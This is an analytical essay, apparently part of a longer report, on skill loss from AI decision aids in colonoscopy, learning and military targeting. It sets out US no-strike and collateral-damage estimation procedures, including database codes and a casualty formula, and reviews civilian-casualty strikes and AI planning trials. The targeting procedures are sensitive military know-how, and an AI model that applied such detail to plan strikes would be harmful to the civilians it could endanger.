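The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera, especially for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the live image. The software ran only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

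Before doctors began using the software, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After they began using it, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 patients (22.4%) they examined without it. This is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned to search properly.

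The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and other conditions also changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see patients from the waiting list. Examinations of the kind studied rose from 795 to 1,382. Total workload may have risen much less, because these examinations partly replaced screening. But patients from the waiting list may differ from those seen earlier.

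The later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but they were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. After the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were 60 or older, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The researchers could not fully adjust for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for 37% of patients.

Two other results make it harder to blame AI for the whole drop. When the doctors used the software, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%. That difference could be chance, but a change in the patients would lower detection both with and without the software, while a loss of unaided skill should mainly lower detection without it. The drop was also much larger among the five female doctors (from 37.5% to 22.4%) than among the 14 men (from 25.2% to 22.4%). Unusually high rates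 tend to move back towards the average when measured again, and the centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest drops.

In a 2025 letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues propose that doctors may be reallocating their skill. If software reliably finds growths, doctors may spend less time practising that skill and pay more attention to other tasks, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues, replying to this and other letters, called their own work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials.

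### Later studies found no lasting loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

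| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were 7% lower than at the start, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A loss as large as the one in Poland is therefore unlikely, though the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

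The Norwegian results also have weaknesses as a test of deskilling. AI did not improve the experienced doctors' detection, so they may have paid it little attention and had little chance to come to depend on it. The less experienced doctors had about 17 months more practice by the last phase than in the first, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and suggest that any loss may be temporary. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) describes a Japanese hospital with AI in half of its examination rooms, where adenoma detection in the other half did not decline over three years. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas before the software arrived kept improving without it, and the rest showed no clear change.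 That study was not randomised either, and three years of ordinary practice could also mask some deskilling.

Deskilling is still plausible given these studies, but the Polish figure is not a reliable estimate of its size. The studies also provide little evidence about critiquing systems, because the colonoscopy software marks growths while the doctor is still searching, which makes it closer to a recommender.

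### Learning from answers, explanations and corrections

Short experiments can compare designs more directly. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each person answered three questions that relied on the same nutritional fact. The first tested what they already knew, the second came with some kind of help, and the third tested whether they had learned the fact.

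The researchers measured improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible. When scores rose, this was

(later score − first score) / (1 − first score)

Someone who went from 50% to 75% would score 0.5. The table gives the averages from three experiments. Each experiment also included questions where people heard only whether they were right.

| Kind of help | Improvement while helped | Improvement later, without help | Later improvement after hearing only "right" or "wrong" |
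|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer and explanation from the start | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer, then AI's answer and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| AI's explanation without an answer | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Own answer, then a correction with an explanation | 0.14–0.18 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.14–0.19 |

People who saw the AI's answer did better during the task but learned no more than those who were told only whether they were right. This was true even when they answered before seeing the AI's answer, which is some evidence against the idea that critiquing systems protect skill simply because the person goes first.

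People did learn when they received an explanation and had to work out the answer from it, and when they received a correction of their own attempt with an explanation. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who saw the AI's answer after giving their own may have accepted or rejected it without working through the reasons.

A critic that names and explains a fault but leaves the repair to the person combines features of the two methods that worked. The experiments did not test that combination. Their AI was also always right, and their participants were members of the public tested in the same session, so the experiments can't show what professionals would retain after a year.

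### A tutor built from the blood-bank critic

The group that built AIDA, the critic that sharply reduced technologists' misdiagnoses, also turned it into a tutor for students. *The use of computers in teaching clinical laboratory science* (Miller, Smith and colleagues, 1993) describes how it works. The student interprets a set of test results before seeing the computer's interpretation. The computer then marks only the places where the student has not drawn the right conclusion. If a student rules out an antibody on weak evidence, a message immediately explains the mistake.

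In one of two studies reported in *The Transfusion Medicine Tutor* (Obradovich, 1996), students who used the tutor with an instructor on hand went from 0% correct on a test case to between 80% and 93% on later cases. Students with a passive version, which showed them an expert's solution after each case, went from 7% to 27%. Like the people who saw the AI's answer after giving their own, they learned little from a finished solution. The software gave no feedback during the tests, so the scores reflect what students could do without its help.

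The first group also had a checklist, which they could keep using during the tests, so their results can't be attributed to the software alone. In the other study, 36 students used the tutor without an instructor and went from 19% correct to between 83% and 86%, so the instructor was evidently not essential.

An early version of the tutor gave students complete cases and reacted to their errors. Many students seemed overwhelmed, so the developers added lessons on parts of the task. A critic may be a poor first teacher, because objections are of little use to someone who does not know how to begin.

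### Professionals and trainees using language models

In a study by Shen and Tamkin that Fan describes, professional software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some of them with AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and did not finish significantly faster. Engineers who used the AI while staying engaged with the problem learned more than those who delegated the work. But the engineers chose how to use the AI, and the more motivated ones may have been more likely to stay engaged.

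Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned the design of the AI in a trial with about 1,000 high-school students. According to Fan, an ordinary GPT-4 assistant raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered those on a later exam taken without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% without detectably lowering exam scores.

Of the trials in Fan's review, the one by Kumar and colleagues came closest to testing a critic. In it, 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI evaluated their attempts and guided them. They improved by about one standard deviation on most measures, a large gain. But communicating with empathy is very different from judging evidence, and the AI was meant to teach, whereas a critic in daily work is meant to catch mistakes.

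Ordinary use of AI does not always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Mainly people who asked for explanations gained. Those who had the AI write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

*Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths*, a meta-analysis of 12 randomised trials, found that AI-assisted training taught medical trainees surgical and other invasive procedures better than traditional teaching did, but found no significant difference for assessment and diagnosis. Working out what a building is used for, as in target nomination, is more like diagnosis than surgery.

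People can also learn from critiquing systems in daily work. As Penda Health's clinicians used AI Consult, the tool flagged fewer of their first attempts red, but nobody tested whether the improvement lasted without it.

### Analysts seldom learn whether they were right

None of these experiments involved intelligence analysts. The basic mechanism probably applies to them too, because they also need practice at finding evidence, forming an explanation and looking for what contradicts it. But the experiments can't be used to predict the size of any loss, because an endoscopist repeats much the same visual search many times a week, while an analyst may spend days assembling one target folder from several kinds of source.

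Feedback differs even more. A laboratory can confirm what an endoscopist removed, although missed growths may stay hidden for years. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that reliable expert intuition requires a regular environment and prompt, clear feedback. Target analysts often have neither. If aircraft destroy the clinic that the records list as a storehouse, later images may show only a ruined building. The analyst could count the case as a success and trust the next old record more. If a commander never approves the target, the analyst may learn nothing about it.

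Both designs teach analysts less when they don't learn what was in the building. With a recommender, an analyst who accepts a bad proposal may never find out. A critic at least responds to the analyst's work, but its objection is another judgment from the available records and doesn't reveal what was in the building. The corrections that taught people about nutrition were always right, whereas an analyst who receives wrong objections, or no objection to a bad nomination, could learn the wrong lesson.

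### Why a critic depends on its user's skill

Some deskilling is harmless. Few people need to do long division by hand, because calculators rarely fail and are almost always available. But people who nominate military targets need their own skill most in the cases where the software is wrong, and those may also be the cases where a mistake kills civilians.

The earlier example of 100 yes-or-no decisions shows how a critic's benefit depends on skill. The critic judged three-quarters of answers correctly, and analysts gave way to 60% of justified objections and 20% of false alerts. If a is the share of first answers that are right, the share of final answers that are right is

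0.95a + 0.45(1 − a)

The table shows what happens as the analysts' first answers get worse. In the last column, they can also no longer tell good objections from bad ones, and accept 60% of each.

| First answers right | Final answers right, if analysts can still judge objections | Final answers right, if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 77% |
| 70% | 80% | 73% |
| 60% | 75% | 69% |

If analysts can still judge the critic's objections, a 10-point drop in their own accuracy lowers final accuracy by only 5 points. The critic usefully offsets half the loss, but this makes the loss harder to notice. If analysts also lose the ability to judge objections, final accuracy could fall from 85% to 73% with no change in the software.

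A recommender can also hide a loss of skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people solving logic puzzles later did worse alone than their performance with AI suggested. Less skilled users would be less accurate when the advice is wrong (a lower w in the break-even formula for recommenders), so the recommender would have to be more reliable to be worth using.

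Recommenders may harm the skills of new analysts more than those of experienced ones. An analyst who has only reviewed a recommender's proposals may never learn to build a target folder, whereas the skill of someone who built them for ten years before the software arrived may only fade. If an organisation used a recommender for several years and then switched to a critic, it might find that its newer analysts could not produce the first answers for it to critique.

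van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of how well clinicians do with and without it. For analysts, practice would work best on old cases where someone has since established what the building was. They would have to reach a judgment alone, and then, unlike in most of their work, they could find out whether it was right.

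## No-strike lists and collateral damage estimates as existing critics

US targeting staff already use two procedures that work as critics. One compares each nominated target with the no-strike list. The other, collateral damage estimation, predicts the harm an attack would do to civilians. Each starts with a nomination made by someone else and ends with either no objection or a reason to change or drop it.

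*No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2015) sets out the rules for no-strike lists and collateral damage estimates. A Joint Chiefs of Staff course syllabus (2026) cites a newer version from July 2024, so some details may have changed.

### How a site gets onto the no-strike list

Each regional command, such as Central Command for the Middle East, keeps its own no-strike list. Staff begin by searching the Modernized Integrated Database, the national database of foreign facilities, for certain category codes, such as 43420 for medical clinics and 49610 for primary or secondary schools. The search brings up the most sensitive sites, including embassies, hospitals, schools, places of worship, refugee camps and dams. A second category covers housing, markets, power stations and food stores.

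Intelligence agencies, the armed services, the State Department and allies can propose additions to the no-strike list, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff expect outsiders to send information by fax, phone or e-mail. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supervises the analysts who approve entries and looks for errors such as a wrong code. A command can also list a site before anyone has verified it. This bias towards listing is sensible because leaving a site off can get people killed, whereas adding one wrongly may only delay a strike.

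No-strike lists cover some places more thoroughly than others. If a command already has a target list, analysts use it to decide where to look for protected sites. Without a target list or another defined area of interest, they start with the national capital and then work from the largest cities to the smallest, which leaves small towns until last.

### What a match does

Staff compare the no-strike list with the target lists whenever any of these lists changes, and check each target against the latest no-strike list before an attack. This applies to dynamic targeting too. If a target is on the no-strike list, forces normally can't attack it until the regional commander, or someone the commander designates, takes it off the list. Unlike a doctor, who can dismiss a drug alert, an analyst therefore can't dismiss a match alone. If the protected site is only close to the target, or inside its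 boundary, the attack may still go ahead after a collateral damage estimate.

A site can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, for example by storing weapons in a school. A hospital normally loses protection only after a warning is ignored. When a site loses protection, staff add a second record with a "hostile" code, the commander moves the site to a target list, and staff log the time and the reason. Forces can skip these steps if they are taking fire from the site, or if intelligence confirms its military use and the attack can't wait.

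The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise commands to have the site's civilian record removed from the database if the site shows no sign of returning to civilian use within 12 months. Only the military record then remains. Analysts are supposed to keep the removed record under review. If they don't, and a clinic reopens there in the second year, a search for clinics will miss it.

The list check is an analytical critic with a good rule, but it draws on the same database as many of the nominations. In the running example of the storehouse that became a clinic, the database still codes the building as a storehouse. That error put the building on the list of nominations and kept it off the no-strike list, so comparing the two lists reveals no conflict.

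### The five levels of collateral damage estimation

The analysts who make these estimates qualify in a five-day course. They work through up to five levels. At each of the first four, they draw a hazard area around the target and look for civilian objects inside it. If they find none, the estimate is "low" and they can stop. Otherwise they go to the next level, which usually puts tighter limits on the weapon.

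| Level | Question | Main data | What a low estimate allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is anything civilian within range of any conventional US weapon? | Target outline, imagery, no-strike list, one large hazard radius | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | Would a precision-guided weapon avoid it? | The largest radius for guided weapons | Most guided weapons |
| 3 | Would a particular warhead and fuze avoid it? | A radius for each warhead | That warhead, sometimes with a set fuze |
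| 4 | Would it help to detonate the warhead underground or inside the target? | Distance to nearby buildings and how they are built | That warhead, normally with a delayed fuze |
| 5 | How many civilians would the attack kill or injure? | Floor area and population density by day and night | An attack within the casualty limit, sometimes only at set hours |

At level 1 the analyst also confirms that the target has been identified and is lawful, and checks whether it has a civilian use or could release something toxic. Any target with a known civilian use goes to level 5. A low estimate still leaves some risk, because at the first three levels the hazard area ends where a person standing in the open has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound.

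At level 5 the analyst calculates, for each building affected,

casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet / 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is 1 or 0.25, depending mainly on the weapon and how close the building is. Suppose an attack would affect 2,000 square feet of a nearby block of flats, with a factor of 0.25. The estimate is 2 casualties at night, when there are four people per 1,000 square feet, and 0.75 by day, when there are 1.5, which the analyst rounds up to 1.

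In the 2015 version, the analyst compares these figures with a casualty limit set for the operation. If the limit were 1, the estimate would be low, with the restriction "day attack only". If the figures exceeded the limit at all hours, the nomination would go to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated the decision. The Pentagon dropped the numerical limit from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that without a number, nothing forces commanders to discuss what civilian harm is acceptable.

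As part of this critique, the analyst can also suggest repairs, such as a smaller warhead, a different fuze, another angle of approach, a shifted aim point or a different hour. These changes can save many lives around a real military target, but in suggesting them the analyst assumes that the target is the right one.

### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that the method assumes weapons work as designed and ignores secondary explosions, such as those from stored ammunition. It also leaves out people whose presence nobody can predict, such as drivers and pedestrians, though staff should study the daily pattern of life around a target. Guns of up to 105 mm fired directly from aircraft don't require an estimate. In dynamic targeting, a controller on the ground or the aircrew may make a quick spoken estimate, which the Joint Chiefs call a "degraded mode".

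The most serious gap is mistaken identity. The Joint Staff's briefing *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009) lists five basic questions, starting with "Can I PID [positively identify] the object I want to affect?" By 2015 the question was whether anyone had established the identification, because the Joint Chiefs did not consider this mainly the estimator's job. This division of labour is reasonable, but it means the estimator confirms that an identification exists without testing it. A footnote to the same question reports that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets.

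The rules on the age of evidence have a similar gap. Imagery for an estimate should be no more than 90 days old. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) extended this to 180 days whenever nothing suggested a change in the area, while the 2015 version leaves the extension to the commander. But according to another footnote in the 2015 version, the limit sets no standard for refreshing database entries. An estimate could therefore use a recent photograph of the clinic but rely on a database entry of any age that lists it as a storehouse.

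If the clinic stands well apart from other buildings, the estimate could be low at level 1, the safest rating. The estimator counts people near the target, and counts people inside it only if it has a known civilian use. The estimator would leave out the clinic's patients because the record doesn't show any.

### Belgrade, 1999: an embassy at its old address

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that July that the CIA had nominated the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency as a target. An officer had estimated its position from its street address and the numbering of nearby streets, but picked a building about 300 metres away.

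The embassy had moved to that building in 1996. Reviewers checked the target against several military and intelligence databases, but all of them still listed the embassy at its old address. Nobody asked the American officials who had visited the new embassy.

The officer's error was separate from the error in the databases, so a correct no-strike list would have caught the officer's error. The databases were all out of date in the same way, so checking several of them added nothing, even though it looked like independent confirmation.

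One intelligence officer did suspect that the building was not the arms agency and telephoned colleagues to object, but the warning did not stop the strike.

### Kunduz, 2015: a correct list that nobody matched

The no-strike data were right when an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015. The charity counted 42 dead. It had sent the hospital's coordinates to US forces days earlier, and the hospital was on the no-strike list.

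Central Command published its investigation in April 2016. The crew had taken off early, without a full briefing and without the no-strike list on board, and a communications failure kept them from receiving it in flight. They were looking for a government building that the Taliban had seized. When the coordinates led their sensors to an open field, they chose a large building nearby that seemed to fit the description they had been given but was in fact the hospital.

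The aircraft had no check against the no-strike list. About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, where staff had access to the list but skipped the check, so nobody noticed the match. Even simple software that compared the coordinates with the list automatically might have flagged the match, though someone would have had to act on the warning within that minute.

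The attack probably did not require a formal collateral damage estimate either. The 2015 rules, issued two months after the attack, exempt guns of up to 105 mm, including the kinds that such gunships carry.

### Kabul, 2021: nobody had the job of disagreeing

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, a US drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The strike team had followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing that its driver was preparing another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

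In a report that November, Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Once the team had decided the car was a threat, ordinary errands looked suspicious. The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though Said thought a viewer would have noticed the child only if looking for one.

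A list of protected buildings was little use when the target was a moving car. The team had considered the risk to civilians but wrongly assumed that none were in the courtyard where the car had stopped. The process lacked a check on the identification itself. Said recommended that strike teams working in cities include a red team, a group whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. A red team is a human critic, and in Kabul it would have watched the same video, but it might still have helped because the main problem was how people interpreted the evidence.

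### Minab, 2026: an ignored warning about old data

The best-documented case from the 2026 war against Iran is the strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on 28 February, the first day of the war. The Intercept (2026) reported that it killed at least 175 people, most of them children. The Associated Press article *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) described it as the deadliest reported strike of the war.

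In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the missile, a Tomahawk. According to Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school* (2026), Central Command officers had generated the coordinates from outdated DIA data that still showed the school as part of the adjacent military base. Reuters (2026) and The Washington Post (2026) also reported, citing their own sources, that old or mistaken intelligence was probably the cause.

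This is very close to the clinic example. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require a separate entry for a school on a military base, and tell staff to assume it is still a school unless they confirm otherwise. But that rule helps only if somebody has recorded the school. If the building had no label except the base's, checking it against the no-strike list would have found no match.

The software apparently did warn staff. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts telling staff to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike.

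If the sources are right, the check relied on bad data and was also ignored. The alerts resemble the 30-day rule in the clinic example. The number of alerts isn't public, nor is the number that concerned sites that had not changed. If nearly all the old records were still correct, staff could have learned to dismiss the alerts as doctors do. But the sources describe a decision to save time, which is a different problem from alert fatigue.

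The evidence is weaker than for the other three strikes, because it comes from unnamed officials. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* says CNN also reported that the military had delayed its intelligence review of the strike. In July members of Congress were still demanding the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The most recent account, PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab* (2026), cites officials involved in the inquiry, but PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster and speaks for one side of the war.

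### Why more checks on the same record add little

A critic that shares the nominator's data shares the nominator's errors, however many times staff run it.

Suppose a share k of wrong nominations comes from errors in data that every check uses, so that no check can detect them. Suppose also that each check independently misses a share m of the other wrong nominations. After n checks, the share of wrong nominations that still get through is

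k + (1 − k)mⁿ

If the existing information can't reveal the error in half of all wrong nominations (k = 0.5), and each check misses 20% of the other errors (m = 0.2), one check lets through 60 of every 100 wrong nominations. Three checks let through about 50, and so do ten. If a new source of information cut k to 0.25, three checks would let through about 26. These numbers are invented, but they show why calling someone who has been to the building may help more than adding a fourth reviewer with the same folder.

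Independent data are not enough either. In Kunduz, the people who ran the hospital had supplied its coordinates, but the strike still happened because nobody compared them with the target's. The alerts about old intelligence in the Iran campaign would also have helped only if someone had stopped to look for a newer source.

### What remains of the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff

After the Kabul strike and press investigations of other attacks, the Pentagon adopted a plan in 2022 to reduce civilian harm. Just Security describes more than 100 actions over four years, including setting up teams at the regional commands to study the civilian environment around military operations and assess harm. The plan also called for red teams to counter bias in targeting. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was to support the work, and the Department of Defense's *Report on the Establishment of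 the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* cites the 2023 defence act as the Center's legal basis. ProPublica reports a staff of about 200 across the military, including about 30 at the Center.

Most of this did not last. In March 2025, Ismay and Khan reported in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was moving to close both the Center and the Pentagon's policy office for civilian harm. That June, *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025) reported that the Army had folded the Center into unrelated policy offices. The Intercept (2026), citing a new report, said the Center's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. The Pentagon also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments.

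Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reported in August that senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme and that the Pentagon might restore part of it. It isn't publicly clear how many commands still use red teams for targeting.

Nobody has shown that these cuts caused the mistake at Minab, where staff reportedly had a warning and did not act on it. But the teams at the commands were supposed to learn where civilians lived, worked and went to school, and their work could have given reviewers information that did not come from the target's own record.

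## What critiquing costs in time

The officials who reportedly ignored warnings about old data before the Minab strike did so to save time. Staff may skip even an accurate critiquing system if they think it will slow them down.

With a critic, an analyst first has to prepare a nomination. The critic then has to run, and someone has to resolve any objections. The average time for each nomination is

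mean time = generation + check + (share flagged × resolution)

Suppose an analyst takes 30 minutes to prepare a nomination and the critic takes 1 minute to check it. The critic flags 12% of nominations, and each objection takes 15 minutes to resolve. The mean time per nomination is 30 + 1 + (0.12 × 15), or 32.8 minutes.

If a recommender produces the nomination and the analyst reviews it for 5 minutes before the same critic checks it, the mean time is 5 + 1 + 1.8, or 7.8 minutes.

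The critic adds 2.8 minutes whether a person or the recommender produces the nomination, so the 25-minute difference comes entirely from having a person produce it. These figures are invented, but the conclusion does not depend much on the share of nominations the critic flags. Even if the critic objected to all of the recommender's nominations, the mean time would be 21 minutes.

False alerts and waits for new photographs could make critiquing take longer than this. If only 15.5% of objections were right, as in the first base-rate example for drug orders, analysts would spend just over an hour and a half resolving objections for each real fault they found. If one nomination in 100 had to wait two days for a new photograph, the mean time to finish would rise from 32.8 to about 61 minutes, though analysts could work on other targets in the meantime.

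### Saving time without recommending a target

Much of the 30 minutes may go to finding information. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme to bring AI into military operations. He said that before such software, staff spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

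If that were true of the 30-minute nomination, the analyst would spend 29 minutes collecting data and about 1 minute thinking. Software that cut the collecting to 3 minutes, without proposing a target, would reduce the mean time with a critic to about 7 minutes, slightly less than the recommender takes in the example.

Cukor was giving a rough impression, not a measurement. Collecting data by hand may also be how an analyst notices that a record is old. But the calculation suggests that an organisation could save most of that time without having a machine choose the target.

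### What people did when the time ran short

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested whether people rely more on a computer when they are in a hurry. They analysed results from 16 people, mostly students, who had to match missiles to planned missions. One of the researchers, M. L. Cummings, also worked on the Tomahawk ranking test.

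Participants could match the missiles by hand or ask the computer for a complete set of matches. The computer's solution always obeyed the strict rules, such as using the right type of warhead, but was usually not the best available.

Each person did the task twice, with five minutes each time. In one version, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the priorities of the missions, leaving 90 seconds to plan again. The odds of making more requests to the computer were twice as high in this version (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Overall performance did not differ significantly between the two versions. Boussemart and colleagues suggest that the pressure may have been too mild to matter, or that the computer's help made up for it.

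The new orders also gave people a second problem to solve, so someone who asked for help once per plan would have asked twice even without a tight deadline. The researchers checked that the two versions were about equally hard before the orders changed, but that check doesn't separate the effect of hurrying from the effect of starting again.

The participant who scored best under pressure considered the computer's plan good enough, requested it and then improved two assignments. Others refused to use an algorithm they didn't know. Several said afterwards that they should have asked for help when the orders changed but had been under too much pressure to think clearly.

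The study did not include wrong advice or a critic, and trained strike planners might behave differently. Still, it gives some reason to expect that analysts who are supposed to produce their own nominations will turn to a recommender, if they have one, when time is short. Some participants forgot to ask for help, which suggests that a critic should run automatically in urgent cases.

### Air Force trials of AI planners

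Since 2025 the US Air Force has held trials in Las Vegas in which companies build AI planning tools and military crews use them in simulated operations. The tools are recommenders. Most of the trials are called DASH, and a larger one in May 2026 was called MASH.

| Trial | Task | People without AI | AI or people using it | Share of plans that were workable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to identified targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | About 70% for one AI tool |
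| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan operations involving several services | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 48% for people, 97% for the best AI tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identify possible targets, match weapons and plan | One task in 50–60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time | Not reported |

Claims about the speed gain in DASH 2 vary widely. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) put the gain at about 400-fold by comparing the number of plans produced per minute. By the same figures, the wait for a set of plans fell 120-fold. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, said the gain was 16-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025).

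Ohlund also said that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person who spent 10 seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes per problem. The software ranked its solutions so that people didn't have to review them all, but ranked lists did not protect people from wrong recommendations in the targeting experiment by Rovira and colleagues.

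Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* that the tools were about as accurate as people. However, Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense that some of the AI plans would not have worked, and that the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. A reviewer might need more than a few seconds to notice such a mistake.

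DASH 3 gives the best evidence for recommenders in military planning. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the best tool was faster than the human planners and about twice as likely to produce a workable plan. A reviewer could spend 18 minutes checking one of its plans and still finish as soon as the people working without AI.

The comparison favoured the software, though, partly because it set the best of several tools against the typical human result. Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material, but the company behind the best tool had reorganised all of its data beforehand. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and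 producing a plan is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of the process.

The figures for MASH come from one officer's description in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). He compared his team's work with the tool to its work a week earlier, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Ohlund said the analysis was still under way. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes a later trial and again reports faster decisions, but gives no figures for speed or for the share of plans that worked.

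These trials show that AI can save a great deal of planning time. But a workable plan can still target a clinic if the building's use was recorded wrongly. The published results contain little information about how well the tools or their users would detect such an error.

### What Maven's speed figures count

The Maven Smart System, built mainly by the software company Palantir, is the Pentagon's main AI targeting software. It combines data from drones, satellites and other sources on one map, marks possible targets and can rank the aircraft or weapons available to attack them. According to Defense One (2026), Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target.

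The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has developed its use of Maven through Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that began in 2020. MeriTalk (2024) describes the goal as a "digital target pass", in which AI picks out possible targets and the system sends them to the unit that will fire. Speeding up that step would not shorten legal review or a commander's approval.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in one exercise in the series, decisions that might have taken up to five hours took one hour. This time covers both identifying a target and working out how to respond to it, so it is fairly close to the time for a nomination.

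Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Kahn and colleagues cite this work for a hundredfold reduction in the time needed to target accurately, but Probasco compared staff numbers. Doing the same work with far fewer people is a large gain in productivity, but it doesn't mean that each target took a hundredth of the time.

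Probasco also reports that army leaders want units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. At that rate, even the small amount of time a critic adds becomes a problem. If a critic flagged 12% of 1,000 nominations an hour and each objection took 15 minutes to resolve, the unit would need 30 people working full-time on objections. Reviewing each nomination for 5 minutes would take another 83 people. A cell of 20 could keep up only by checking far less.

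Most published figures for the 2026 war against Iran are counts of targets struck. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. A tenfold increase is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), which quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, describing the assault as nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. Cooper may have been comparing more than the number of targets, but US forces clearly could mount very large attacks before Maven.

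The number of targets struck also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available and how many targets staff had prepared before the war, so it can't show how long each nomination took.

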